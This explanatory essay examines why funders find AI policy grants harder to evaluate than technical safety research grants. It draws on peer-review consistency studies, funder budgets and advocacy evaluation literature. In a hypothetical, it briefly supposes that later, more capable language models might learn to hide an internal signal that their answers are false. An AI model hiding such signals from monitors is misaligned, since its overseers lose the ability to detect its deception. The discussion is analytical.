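# Why AI policy grants are harder for funders to evaluate than technical research grants

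## What a funder has to judge in a research grant and in a policy grant

Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the work that aims to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI, through two broad kinds of grant. Technical research grants fund research on making AI systems safe, including alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals what it is computing), and tests of what a model can do. Policy grants fund work meant to change what governments or companies do about AI, from legal scholarship to lobbying. Policy grants have a reputation for being harder to evaluate, both before and after the money goes out.

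Two hypothetical applications each request $500,000 for one year. In the first, four researchers want to find out whether a language model carries some internal signal when it gives an answer that its own information suggests is false. In the second, a small group in Washington wants to brief congressional staff on how AI companies should report dangerous incidents.

A year after receiving a technical research grant, researchers might send the funder a paper, their code and a dataset. The funder can give these to an independent specialist, who can rerun the experiment and try the method on a different model to see whether the result holds. The specialist can't say whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely, so the research grant isn't simple to judge either. But the specialist can find out in a few weeks whether the researchers did what they promised and did it competently.

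The Washington group sends a list of seventy meetings, three memos and a copy of a bill that is in committee. One clause looks a lot like a paragraph in the second memo, but two other organisations had asked for the same clause, and the staffer who drafted it will only talk by phone, if at all. The bill may pass next year, in four years, or never. If it passes, companies may report so many trivial incidents that the regulator stops reading the reports. The funder can count the meetings and read the memos, but it mostly has to guess whether the group influenced the bill, whether the bill will pass, and whether it would do any good.

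### Research, advice, advocacy, lobbying

Policy grants vary widely in how hard they are to judge, and the briefing group is towards the harder end. On incident reporting, policy research would compare the reporting rules in aviation and medicine and publish the comparison. Advice to officials means helping people who are already writing a rule, usually by answering their questions in private. Advocacy is organised effort to win support for the rule among officials or the public. Lobbying is advocacy aimed at particular legislation, such as asking a senator to vote for a named bill. US tax law allows charities registered under section 501(c)(3) to do only limited lobbying, while 501(c)(4) organisations may lobby freely but cannot offer their donors a tax deduction. One group often does several of these things with the same staff.

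A policy grant that funds research looks much like a technical grant. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, ran an open call until January 2026, its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for technical projects, policy reports, legal analysis and academic work. It wanted a realistic scope, clear questions, a lead researcher with a good record and, often, a target venue for publication, which is about what a chemistry funder would ask for. Some of the eligible subjects, such as security standards for model weights, are hard to tell apart from technical safety work. The one extra test was whether at least one plausible finding would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

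An outsider can inspect a policy paper and judge it. An adviser's work is mostly conversation, an advocate tries to change other people's minds, and a lobbyist seeks a vote that many others also worked for. The closer a grant gets to persuasion, the less a funder has to inspect, so policy grants are not all equally hard to evaluate.

### The stages of a grant

Any grant starts with an aim and a theory of change, the stated steps by which the money is supposed to lead to a better outcome. Coefficient Giving's governance call put the theory of change first among its criteria, ahead of the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. These three criteria counted most in judging a short first form that applicants could fill in within an hour. Those who passed wrote a fuller proposal, and an investigator took over the promising ones.

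The investigator then has to estimate what success would be worth. Coefficient Giving sets a numerical bar for its global health grants, declining those it doesn't expect to do over 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone earning $50,000 a year. It does not apply that bar to AI safety. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Coefficient Giving mainly funds, AI grantmakers mostly rely on heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. They use arithmetic for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to get through Congress. This imprecision affects both technical and policy grants, so it can't by itself make one harder to evaluate than the other.

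Funders also have to judge the people applying. Applicants supply most of the information and may skew it, so investigators also talk to former colleagues and to neutral experts who can judge the applicant's output. In policy work, they also have to judge what impression someone will make on politicians. 80,000 Hours often heard the remark "I don't think this person would come across well on Capitol Hill."

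Funders rarely give a plain yes or no. They can pay for part of the plan or promise more money if the group reaches a milestone. Coefficient Giving said in its governance call that it usually starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and considers renewal once it has seen some results. After making a grant, the funder keeps in touch with the grantee, anywhere from once a year to every other week.

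Finally, the funder has to judge what the grant achieved, which decides whether it is renewed. This is also how funders are supposed to get better at choosing grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, counts more than a decade of watching what its grants did or didn't achieve among the organization's main strengths. A funder can learn this way only to the extent that it can see what a grant did.

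### Answering applications and creating projects

The discussion so far assumes that somebody has applied, but grantmakers also create the projects they want. Hazell (2026) describes both approaches in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's governance and policy team. "Passive" grantmaking means investigating proposals that arrive, though the grantmaker can still reshape the budget, suggest a hire or tie the second half of the money to results. "Active" grantmaking means deciding what is missing, writing the plan for it and finding someone to run it. In a modest example, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship teaching practical policy skills, and the suggestion and a grant persuaded it to do so. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened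 in September 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

When a funder creates a project, it writes the theory of change itself instead of testing an applicant's. The new organisation also has no record to check, so the funder mostly has to judge the founder. Muehlhauser writes that creating projects takes far more staff capacity per dollar than answering proposals or renewing old grants.

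Coefficient Giving gives that reason for closing its governance call on 25 January 2026. In a notice on the call's page, it says it expects total giving to AI governance to grow during the year, and that staff will spend more of their time finding and filling gaps themselves. It says more calls are likely but gives no date. Nothing in the notice suggests that governance proposals had proved too hard to evaluate. Still, unknown policy groups have lost their most obvious way to seek money from the largest funder.

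### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it began offering free advice to other large donors, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the recommendations of part-time evaluators. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small early grants from 2017 on, closed in August 2026. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which covers technical safety and governance and typically gives less than $150,000 at a time.

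The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most recent figures for the field. Manifund, itself a small funding platform, last updated it on 1 November. The main figures are below. Many are estimates or targets, and the staff column includes people in operations.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
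| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (as the Long-Term Future Fund) | $4M | 1 |

Some of the newer funders matter for policy groups. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic ran an open call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. It closed on 23 October 2026. Lightcone Commons, a platform where each funder chooses which evaluators to defer to, had decided its first round of grants by mid-November. The OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for safety grants and, as of 1 November, had not published a list of those it has made.

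Manifund's $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving is not a second source, because it comes from Muehlhauser's May post, which put the year's AI grants from Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) "in the neighborhood of $1 billion". Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives newer figures of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026, with $352 million of that committed in August. These totals cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and do not show how much goes to policy. The public grants database lists only about $287 million for 2026. Adding three large grants that Manifund found missing from it brings the visible total to roughly $530 million. The $1 billion is plausible, but so far only Coefficient Giving's own statements support about half of it.

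### The shortage of grantmakers

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were working full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He called it a low-confidence estimate that took twenty minutes. The staff figures in Manifund's full November table add up to about 140, but they include operations and communications staff. Coefficient Giving alone now has 43 grants staff on its AI-focused teams, and if most of them investigate grants, the true number is probably near the top of Hazell's 30 to 60 range or above it. Funding has grown too. Manifund's table adds up to about $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting, so even 60 investigators would be handling around $30 million each.

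Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected or left in a queue because nobody had time to look at them properly. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. In September it still named staff time as its main constraint.

The blogger Scott Alexander questioned the shortage in the comments under Muehlhauser's post. He said he could name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why Coefficient Giving could not give out millions after a month or two of looking if part-timers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund could. Muehlhauser answered that some such groups want a wider mix of funders, some could use more money well but not well enough to meet the funding bar, and others are waiting in the queue. He added that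 most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and creating projects, which takes longer than responding to applications. His answer is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. The shortage looks real for starting new organisations and much less clear for giving established ones more money.

Most of the people making this case work or worked at Coefficient Giving, which was hiring. But an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026), that evaluators' hours are the main obstacle to spending billions well. The manager thinks the field's bigger problem is failing to notice underrated ideas, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to learn to notice them.

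Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of grantmakers had held back technical grants too, and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready to fund. A shortage of grantmakers limits the hours available, which does the most harm where each grant needs more time. A little evidence suggests that policy grants do. The Long-Term Future Fund's closing post lists work "adjacent to policy and non-partisan advocacy" among the grants that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal and reputational risk for the fund's parent charity. The list also includes grants to individuals and to for-profit companies, so policy was only part of the problem.

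The pressure may well grow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, but warns that many safety funders' fortunes would shrink together in an AI crash.

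People who argue that policy grants take more of an investigator's time and still leave more uncertainty point to five difficulties. First, a law can take years to pass and longer to show any effect, but the funder has to decide on renewal after a year or two. Second, when a policy does change, several groups have usually pushed for it, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the grant. Third, much of the work happens in private conversations with officials, which makes a grant's effect even harder to judge. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. Fourth, advocacy can provoke a backlash that leaves its own cause worse off, and some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants for this reason. Fifth, much advocacy and lobbying produces few legible outputs, so there may be no paper, code or dataset to send to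 a specialist.

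## How reliably technical research grants can be judged

Technical research has large advantages over policy work when funders evaluate grants. Once a team has published its paper and code, a rival group can test the result without asking the team's permission or relying on its account of how the project went.

Funders of technical research also get free expert reviews. In 2021, submissions to NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, closed on 28 May. By 3 August, 99.7% of them had at least three reviews, and authors received decisions on 28 September. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers assessed the papers without seeing the authors' names. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the programme that year, describe the process in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). A funder whose grantee finished a paper in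 May could therefore have three independent expert reviews of it by the autumn. Memos to congressional staff have no comparable review system.

### Two committees reading the same paper

Reviews of technical research depend a good deal on who writes them. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that both reviewed. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

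The two committees agreed on three papers out of four, but a conference rejects most of what it receives, and two committees can easily agree on rejections. Of the papers one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. A stricter conference would have been less consistent. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers as talks or "spotlights", and only three papers were on both lists. A funder with a high bar is in much the same position as that stricter conference.

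In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the 2014 data, which they had collected as that year's chairs. After they corrected for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. They point out that a single score mixes fairly objective matters, such as rigour, with subjective ones, such as novelty.

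Neither experiment tested whether the papers' results were true. Conference reviewers mostly read a paper and form a view, but a funder can pay a specialist to rerun the code and find out whether the result holds. Rerunning the code is a much stronger check, but it covers less, because it can't show that the research was worth doing.

### Reviewing an application

Grant reviewers have less evidence than conference reviewers because the research hasn't been done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The 43 reviewers assessed applications from the same set of 25, and neither their scores nor their written critiques showed agreement about quality. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish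 the good from the great*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison article about the experiment, Pier says each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

Pier and colleagues' result may understate how well reviewers agree across the full range of applications. The usual measure of agreement is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, so 0 means the scores are all noise and 1 means perfect agreement. Their estimate was 0, and the data were compatible with anything up to 0.14. But Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing proposals from roughly the top 18%. Reviewers who agree on which proposals are strong and which are weak may still disagree completely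 about how to rank the strong ones. When Erosheva and colleagues looked at the full range of applications, using 2,076 sent to the NIH and 72 sent to another biomedical programme, agreement was above 0.6 in both sets.

Reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones but struggle to tell the good ones apart. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of a hypothetical funding line an application fell for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

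The largest and newest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average agreement of 0.50 to 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75 for "good" agreement. Habitually harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement, so replacing them would barely help. Hand-picked specialists agreed with each other slightly less than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

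Asking an expert may not settle whether a funder should support a technical project. Two experts will probably agree on whether the statistics are right, but they may well disagree on whether the project deserves $500,000, even when no politics or confidential information is involved.

### What review scores predict

Reviewers could disagree with each other and still, on average, give better scores to the grants that turn out to be more productive. Two economists tested this on 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, matching each grant's review score to the papers, citations and patents that followed. They compared grants from the same review panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, earlier grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer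 papers and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers' scores evidently reflected something beyond what was on applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data without the grants that scored outside the best 20%, since the NIH seldom funded those by then. Among the remaining 102,740 grants, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the review scores would put them in the right order about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and a lottery could choose among them.

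The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Research output is very uneven. The median grant in the data led to 116 citations and the average grant to 291. An agency that makes thousands of grants gains from scores that improve its odds by 15%, even if they are useless for predicting any one project. Such scores barely help a funder choose between two good proposals. Most AI safety funders probably make too few research grants for such a small advantage to show up in their results.

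The evidence from published papers is similar. Seven years after NeurIPS accepted 414 papers in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up their citations and found no significant correlation with the reviewers' quality scores (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). They also traced 680 of the rejected papers and found a weak but real correlation (0.22). One rejected paper has since been cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

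### Sound research and lower risk

Foundations that fund AI safety research want to make a catastrophe less likely, and neither reviews nor citation counts measure that. Researchers may cite a technique thousands of times because it makes AI systems more useful, and the technique may speed up the development it was supposed to make safer.

Suppose the four researchers in the earlier project find a signal that a language model's answer contradicts its own information, and two other groups reproduce it. The work is sound, but whether it lowers the risk depends on several other things. An AI company has to build the signal into its monitoring and act on the alarms. The signal has to keep working in later, more capable models, including ones whose training might teach them to hide it. And the dangerous behaviour has to involve the kind of falsehood the signal detects. A specialist learns little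 about any of this by rerunning the code.

People in the field often argue about these further steps. In 2024 one outside analyst reviewed the published grants of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and classed about two thirds of that year's $28 million in technical safety grants as funding for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. The analyst worried that measurement wouldn't stop anyone from building dangerous systems or cause anyone to act. A member of the funder's staff replied that the published list was incomplete, and that test results could make people more willing to adopt safeguards, particularly costly ones.

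The people in that exchange disagreed about what companies and governments would do with the benchmark results, not about whether the benchmarks were well made. According to the staff member, a benchmark reduces risk by changing decisions in companies and perhaps in parliaments, which is also what a policy grant is for. The funder can inspect a benchmark far more closely than a series of private briefings, but the benchmark's effect on those decisions is just as uncertain.

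Theoretical work has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent roughly a decade on the mathematics of idealised agents, hoping to understand them before anyone built one. In 2024 it switched its main effort to communications and policy. A mathematician in 2016 could have confirmed that the institute's proofs were correct, but could not have helped a funder judge whether this was the right mathematics to do.

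Technical researchers can test a method for finding flaws in a model by deliberately planting a flaw and having a second team use the method to look for it. Policy researchers can't run an equivalent experiment on a legislature. But a planted flaw may differ from one that develops by itself in a much more capable system, so a successful test shows that the method can work, not that it will work on such a system. Alignment researchers disagree about how much weight to give these tests.

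### Looking back at past grants

If research leaves so much for outsiders to inspect, they should be able to count its successes afterwards. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried this for two rounds of small grants that were at least two years old. The larger round gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, whom the committee chose through independent voting and discussion, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Sempere searched briefly for each grantee online, mostly without contacting anyone, and compared the findings with what one might have hoped for.

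| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere skipped five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, but Sempere could find little about six others. The success rate was 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six went well. These six were also larger, at about $48,000 each against $30,000 for the rest, so the missing information covers more than a third of the money. Sempere first took the lack of information as a bad sign, then followed up on some grantees and learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

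Sempere's review is only a loose test of research grants, because the fund also paid for other things and the review doesn't separate the two. One grant gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. Sempere could see that the average audience had risen from about 20,000 views to 107,000, but wrote that whether any viewers became researchers or donors was "still uncertain, and difficult to measure". Another grant paid $50,000 towards a community centre in Moscow, which Sempere had to judge largely on its organiser's own report. The review's categories also compare each grant with expectations, so even a grant rated "more successful than expected" has no estimate of how much it reduced the risk.

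An outsider, Sempere, did this check, and he was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar. Research may be easier to check than lobbying, but that only helps a funder if somebody checks it.

The best-known success among small bets is the training programme now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, quoted by Hazell, says the funder gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project by some students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

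Funders hope for results like these, and anyone can count them. But they took years to appear, and five fellows in a summer programme gave very little hint of them. The 80% figure comes from the programme itself, and some of those alumni would have entered the field without it. Berger chose this example to show that small early grants can pay off, so the grants that went nowhere are missing. The results counted here were people in jobs, which a funder could count just as easily for a fellowship that trains congressional staff, so a grant doesn't have to be technical to have countable results.

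### When AI does part of the research

Most of the evidence above predates AI systems that could do much research themselves. A paper with working code used to be decent evidence that its authors knew what they were doing, because they would have had trouble producing it otherwise, but it is becoming weaker evidence. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in research agents, but its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and raises concerns about sustaining peer review.

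The checking that does happen is often superficial. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collects roughly 500 researchers' descriptions of how they verify AI-written code. Of these researchers, 52.8% run the code to see that it works without errors, 19.4% read it, and 7.5% compare its output with an earlier result. Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. If the researchers haven't read their code, a funder's specialist who reruns it and gets the same number has confirmed less than it seems. The specialist would have to read the code or write a new version, which takes much more work.

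Systems that carry out whole research projects have the same weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems up to mid-2026, found that released code was common but that no system had documented an independently validated check that its findings were new. Novelty testing was also harder to classify. When a second person re-coded a sample of ten systems, the two coders agreed 90% of the time on whether a system had released its code and other materials, but only 60% of the time on how it had tested for novelty.

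AI can also reduce the expert time needed to check research. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that looks for errors in a mathematical solution, then decides in a separate step whether each supposed error is real. It aims to discard wrong solutions while keeping nearly all the right ones for human experts to review. The method worked on three mathematical benchmarks, and experts confirmed its findings on mathematical papers. Mathematics is the easiest case, though, because a proof is either valid or it isn't.

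Automatic tests don't measure whether a technical project was worth doing. Funders may well see a large amount of technical work that passes every such test, and get much less help with deciding which of it matters. Some policy work will change in the same way, since competent-looking memos have also become very easy to produce, but there was never an automatic test for memos.

For now, a funder of technical research can catch bad work fairly cheaply by paying someone to examine the code closely, and it can stop funding a team whose results don't hold up. This is valuable because it limits how long money goes to people who can't do what they promised, whereas a funder of private advice to officials may never find out that its grantees can't. But judging whether good technical work has made a catastrophe less likely is about as hard as judging whether policy work has. In both cases, the funder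 has to argue from the theory of change and hope it has the steps right.

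## Stating what a policy grant should change, and when

A funder first has to judge a policy grant's theory of change. The Washington group can easily name its intended outcome, which is that AI companies report dangerous incidents to a regulator and the regulator acts on them. The steps toward that outcome are harder to name, because most depend on people whom neither the group nor the funder controls.

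### A chain that held

Muehlhauser opens Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020) with a case where every step worked. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and over a million people worked at its nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on what could happen to the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" and recalled that building a Senate consensus took three or four weeks. That year the two senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to give former Soviet states money and expertise for securing and dismantling their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated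 more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

This theory of change is about as clear as they get, because a historian can date each step and the last is a count of warheads. But Muehlhauser chose the case because it succeeded, to show how much technology governance can achieve, so a funder can't use it to estimate how often such a chain of events succeeds. That would take a list of every comparable report from those years, including the ones that had no effect, which are rarely written about. Even in this case, the senators' own staff were already working on a similar scheme, which makes it harder to say who deserves the credit.

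Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had no concrete list of "intermediate goals" for AI governance, meaning changes a grant could aim for on the way to a good outcome. Its staff often didn't know whether a goal was achievable, or whether achieving it would help. It therefore spent some of its money on research into which goals were worth pursuing. Funders of technical research can also be unsure about their goals, but they can usually say what a successful project would produce.

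### Multiplying the steps

Here is one possible chain for the Washington group:

1. Congressional staff take up the group's proposal.
2. A member of Congress introduces a bill that contains it.
3. Congress passes the bill with the clause intact.
4. The regulator writes workable rules and enforces them.
5. The reports lead someone to fix a problem that could otherwise have ended in a catastrophe.

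Suppose each of the five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The chance of all five happening is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The 50% is a made-up figure, and it is higher than the real chance of getting a bill through Congress. The table shows the effect on a $500,000 grant if the funder's estimate is off by ten percentage points in the same direction at every step.

| Chance at each step | Chance of all five | Cost per expected success | Chance that 20 such grants all fail |
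|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | $49 million | 81% |
| 50% | 3.1% | $16 million | 53% |
| 60% | 7.8% | $6.4 million | 20% |

An error of ten percentage points is small, since hardly anyone could say with confidence whether a committee is 50% or 60% likely to take up a clause. Yet the grant looks more than seven times better in the bottom row than in the top one, which is easily enough to move it across a funding bar.

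The errors may partly cancel. If each of the five guesses were ten points too high or too low at random, the true figure would lie between 2.3% and 3.5% five times out of eight. But one investigator often makes all five guesses, and someone who is hopeful about Congress is probably hopeful about the regulator too.

The answer also depends on how finely the funder divides the chain. A funder who splits a 50% step into two equally likely steps has to give each about 71% to keep the total the same. Giving each 50% would halve the grant's apparent value.

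Multiplying can underrate a grant in another way. Say the next few years are equally likely to be good ones for AI legislation, with an 80% chance at every step, or bad ones, with a 20% chance. Each step still averages 50%, but the chance of the whole chain rises to 16%, because nearly all the successes come in the good years. The third line should give the chance that the bill passes given that staff and a member of Congress already like it, which is higher than a funder would guess at the outset.

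Open Philanthropy has some evidence on how good its staff are at guesses like these. Staff recommending a grant in any field could attach predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a given date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions, 743 of which staff had marked true or false. The probabilities were about right on average, except that only slightly more than half of the eight predictions of 90% or more came true. But staff were not much good at telling which things would happen. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.217. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.250.

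Most of those forecasts took seconds or minutes, and forecasters usually scored their own predictions. The staff might do better with more effort. Still, an error of ten points at a single step looks small compared with that record, and most of Prieto's sample predictions concern things like hiring, which should be easier to predict than an act of Congress.

The arithmetic is still useful. With only rough figures, it can show a funder which step is weakest, as when a group plans more briefings but the real obstacle is the regulator. It can also rule out a grant that isn't worth its cost even on optimistic figures. But it is a poor way to choose between two policy grants that both look reasonable.

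### Years in which nothing happens

Each step in the chain also needs a date, but political change often doesn't happen on schedule. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns that used similar methods. The campaign for health care reform had run for decades before Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. It failed conspicuously in the early 1990s, then worked through the states and smaller federal measures. Advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions, media work and grassroots organising. By the time presidential candidates wanted a plan, think tanks and advocacy groups had one ready, and foundations had spent years bringing small businesses, which could have blocked reform, into talks.

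The other campaign wanted a cap-and-trade law, which would limit carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Its supporters also worked for more than a decade. They included a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, many large companies, and well-funded environmental groups that had agreed on a single policy. The bill never reached the Senate floor.

A funder writing a theory of change for each campaign in 2005 would have produced two very similar documents. Teles and Schmitt think the different outcomes may have been mostly luck, and that most campaigns, including well-run and well-funded ones, fail as cap and trade did. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much was luck, since the campaigns also differed in what they demanded and from whom. Still, they show that a funder can't infer from a win that the plan was good, or from a loss that it was bad.

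Most of the time, a campaign's funder sees very little happening. An issue can stay off the agenda for decades and then return without warning, and the groups that benefit are those that kept working in the meantime. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview in which Teles and Schmitt look back on their article, Teles compares this to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates spin every day and almost always get an empty one. Their preparation decides whether there is a bullet in the gun when the right chamber comes up, and Teles says an evaluator can't measure this. Schmitt adds that foundations want to know at the start how a grantee will reach its goal in two or three years, or five if they are generous.

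AI policy is much newer than health policy, but there are signs of the same slowness. The European AI & Society Fund, which pays for public-interest work on AI policy, writes in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* that many of its grantees' court victories and advocacy campaigns in 2025 took many years of continuous work.

Even after a law passes, a funder has to wait to see whether it lasts. Congress passed a celebrated tax reform in 1986 that later changes gradually undid, while airline deregulation lasted despite strong initial opposition. A chain of expected results that ends with "the bill passes" therefore stops too early.

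### Whether interim goals help

Milestones, such as a sponsor in the first year and a committee hearing in the second, give a funder something to check when a law is expected to take eight years, but Teles and Schmitt warn against relying on them. A win in one state may come from local circumstances that exist nowhere else, and an early success can alert the opposition. A small law can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, while the people who pushed for it are too tired to continue. If that is right, a weak incident-reporting law could count as a milestone in the Washington group's plan and make a strong one less likely. Teles and Schmitt would rather have funders judge the organisation, especially how well it adapts when things change, and judge their grants together over a long period.

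Other evaluators think this gives up too soon. In *A User's Guide to Advocacy Evaluation Planning* (Harvard Family Research Project, 2009), Julia Coffman tells advocates to map their activities, interim outcomes and policy goals, and choose what to measure, when they design the campaign. Her interim outcomes include a new champion in the legislature, a larger base of supporters and more willingness among policymakers to act. A group with a ten-year strategy might have a three-year evaluation, because the funder has to decide whether to continue. If that evaluation measured only whether the law had passed, a good campaign that hadn't won yet would count as a failure.

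Coffman's example in *What's Different About Evaluating Advocacy and Policy Change?* is the Million Mom March of 2000, when up to 750,000 people gathered in Washington to protest weak gun laws. As far as she could tell, the march didn't change gun policy, at least not right away. It did lead to 75 local chapters that went on lobbying, and a friend of hers who had never been politically active became a leading figure in one of them. The chapters were a real result that a funder could have counted within a year or two, but the example doesn't show whether they brought better gun laws any closer.

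*Lessons About Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy Across Multiple Campaigns and Foundations* (Foster, Harrington and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to four American programmes that cost between $29 million and $150 million each. The evaluators drew up a theory of change for each programme, tracked interim outcomes and interviewed policymakers. In Texas, advocates wanted the state to extend Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to more adults. They won over religious groups and chambers of commerce and argued that expansion was in the state's economic interest, an argument that seemed to have helped in other states, but Texas refused. Because the evaluators had followed the campaign closely, they could conclude that the advocates had done good work and that the elected officials were not open to economic arguments.

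Interim measures seem to be a reasonable test of whether a group is competent, which is useful when deciding whether to fund the same people again. They seem to be a weak test of whether the group's law will pass, since a campaign can meet one interim goal after another and still lose.

### Scoring the odds

In *Assessing Advocacy*, Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau try to estimate a campaign's odds of success. They worked with the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group and wrote partly in answer to Teles and Schmitt. They score a campaign from 1 to 5 on each of nine conditions, grouped into three stages.

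| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Institutions that function well enough to act; events that create demand for the policy; a workable solution |
| Adoption | A flexible plan; a strong campaign leader; influential allies; a mobilised public; powerful champions among the decision-makers |
| Implementation | A body with the will and the means to carry the policy out |

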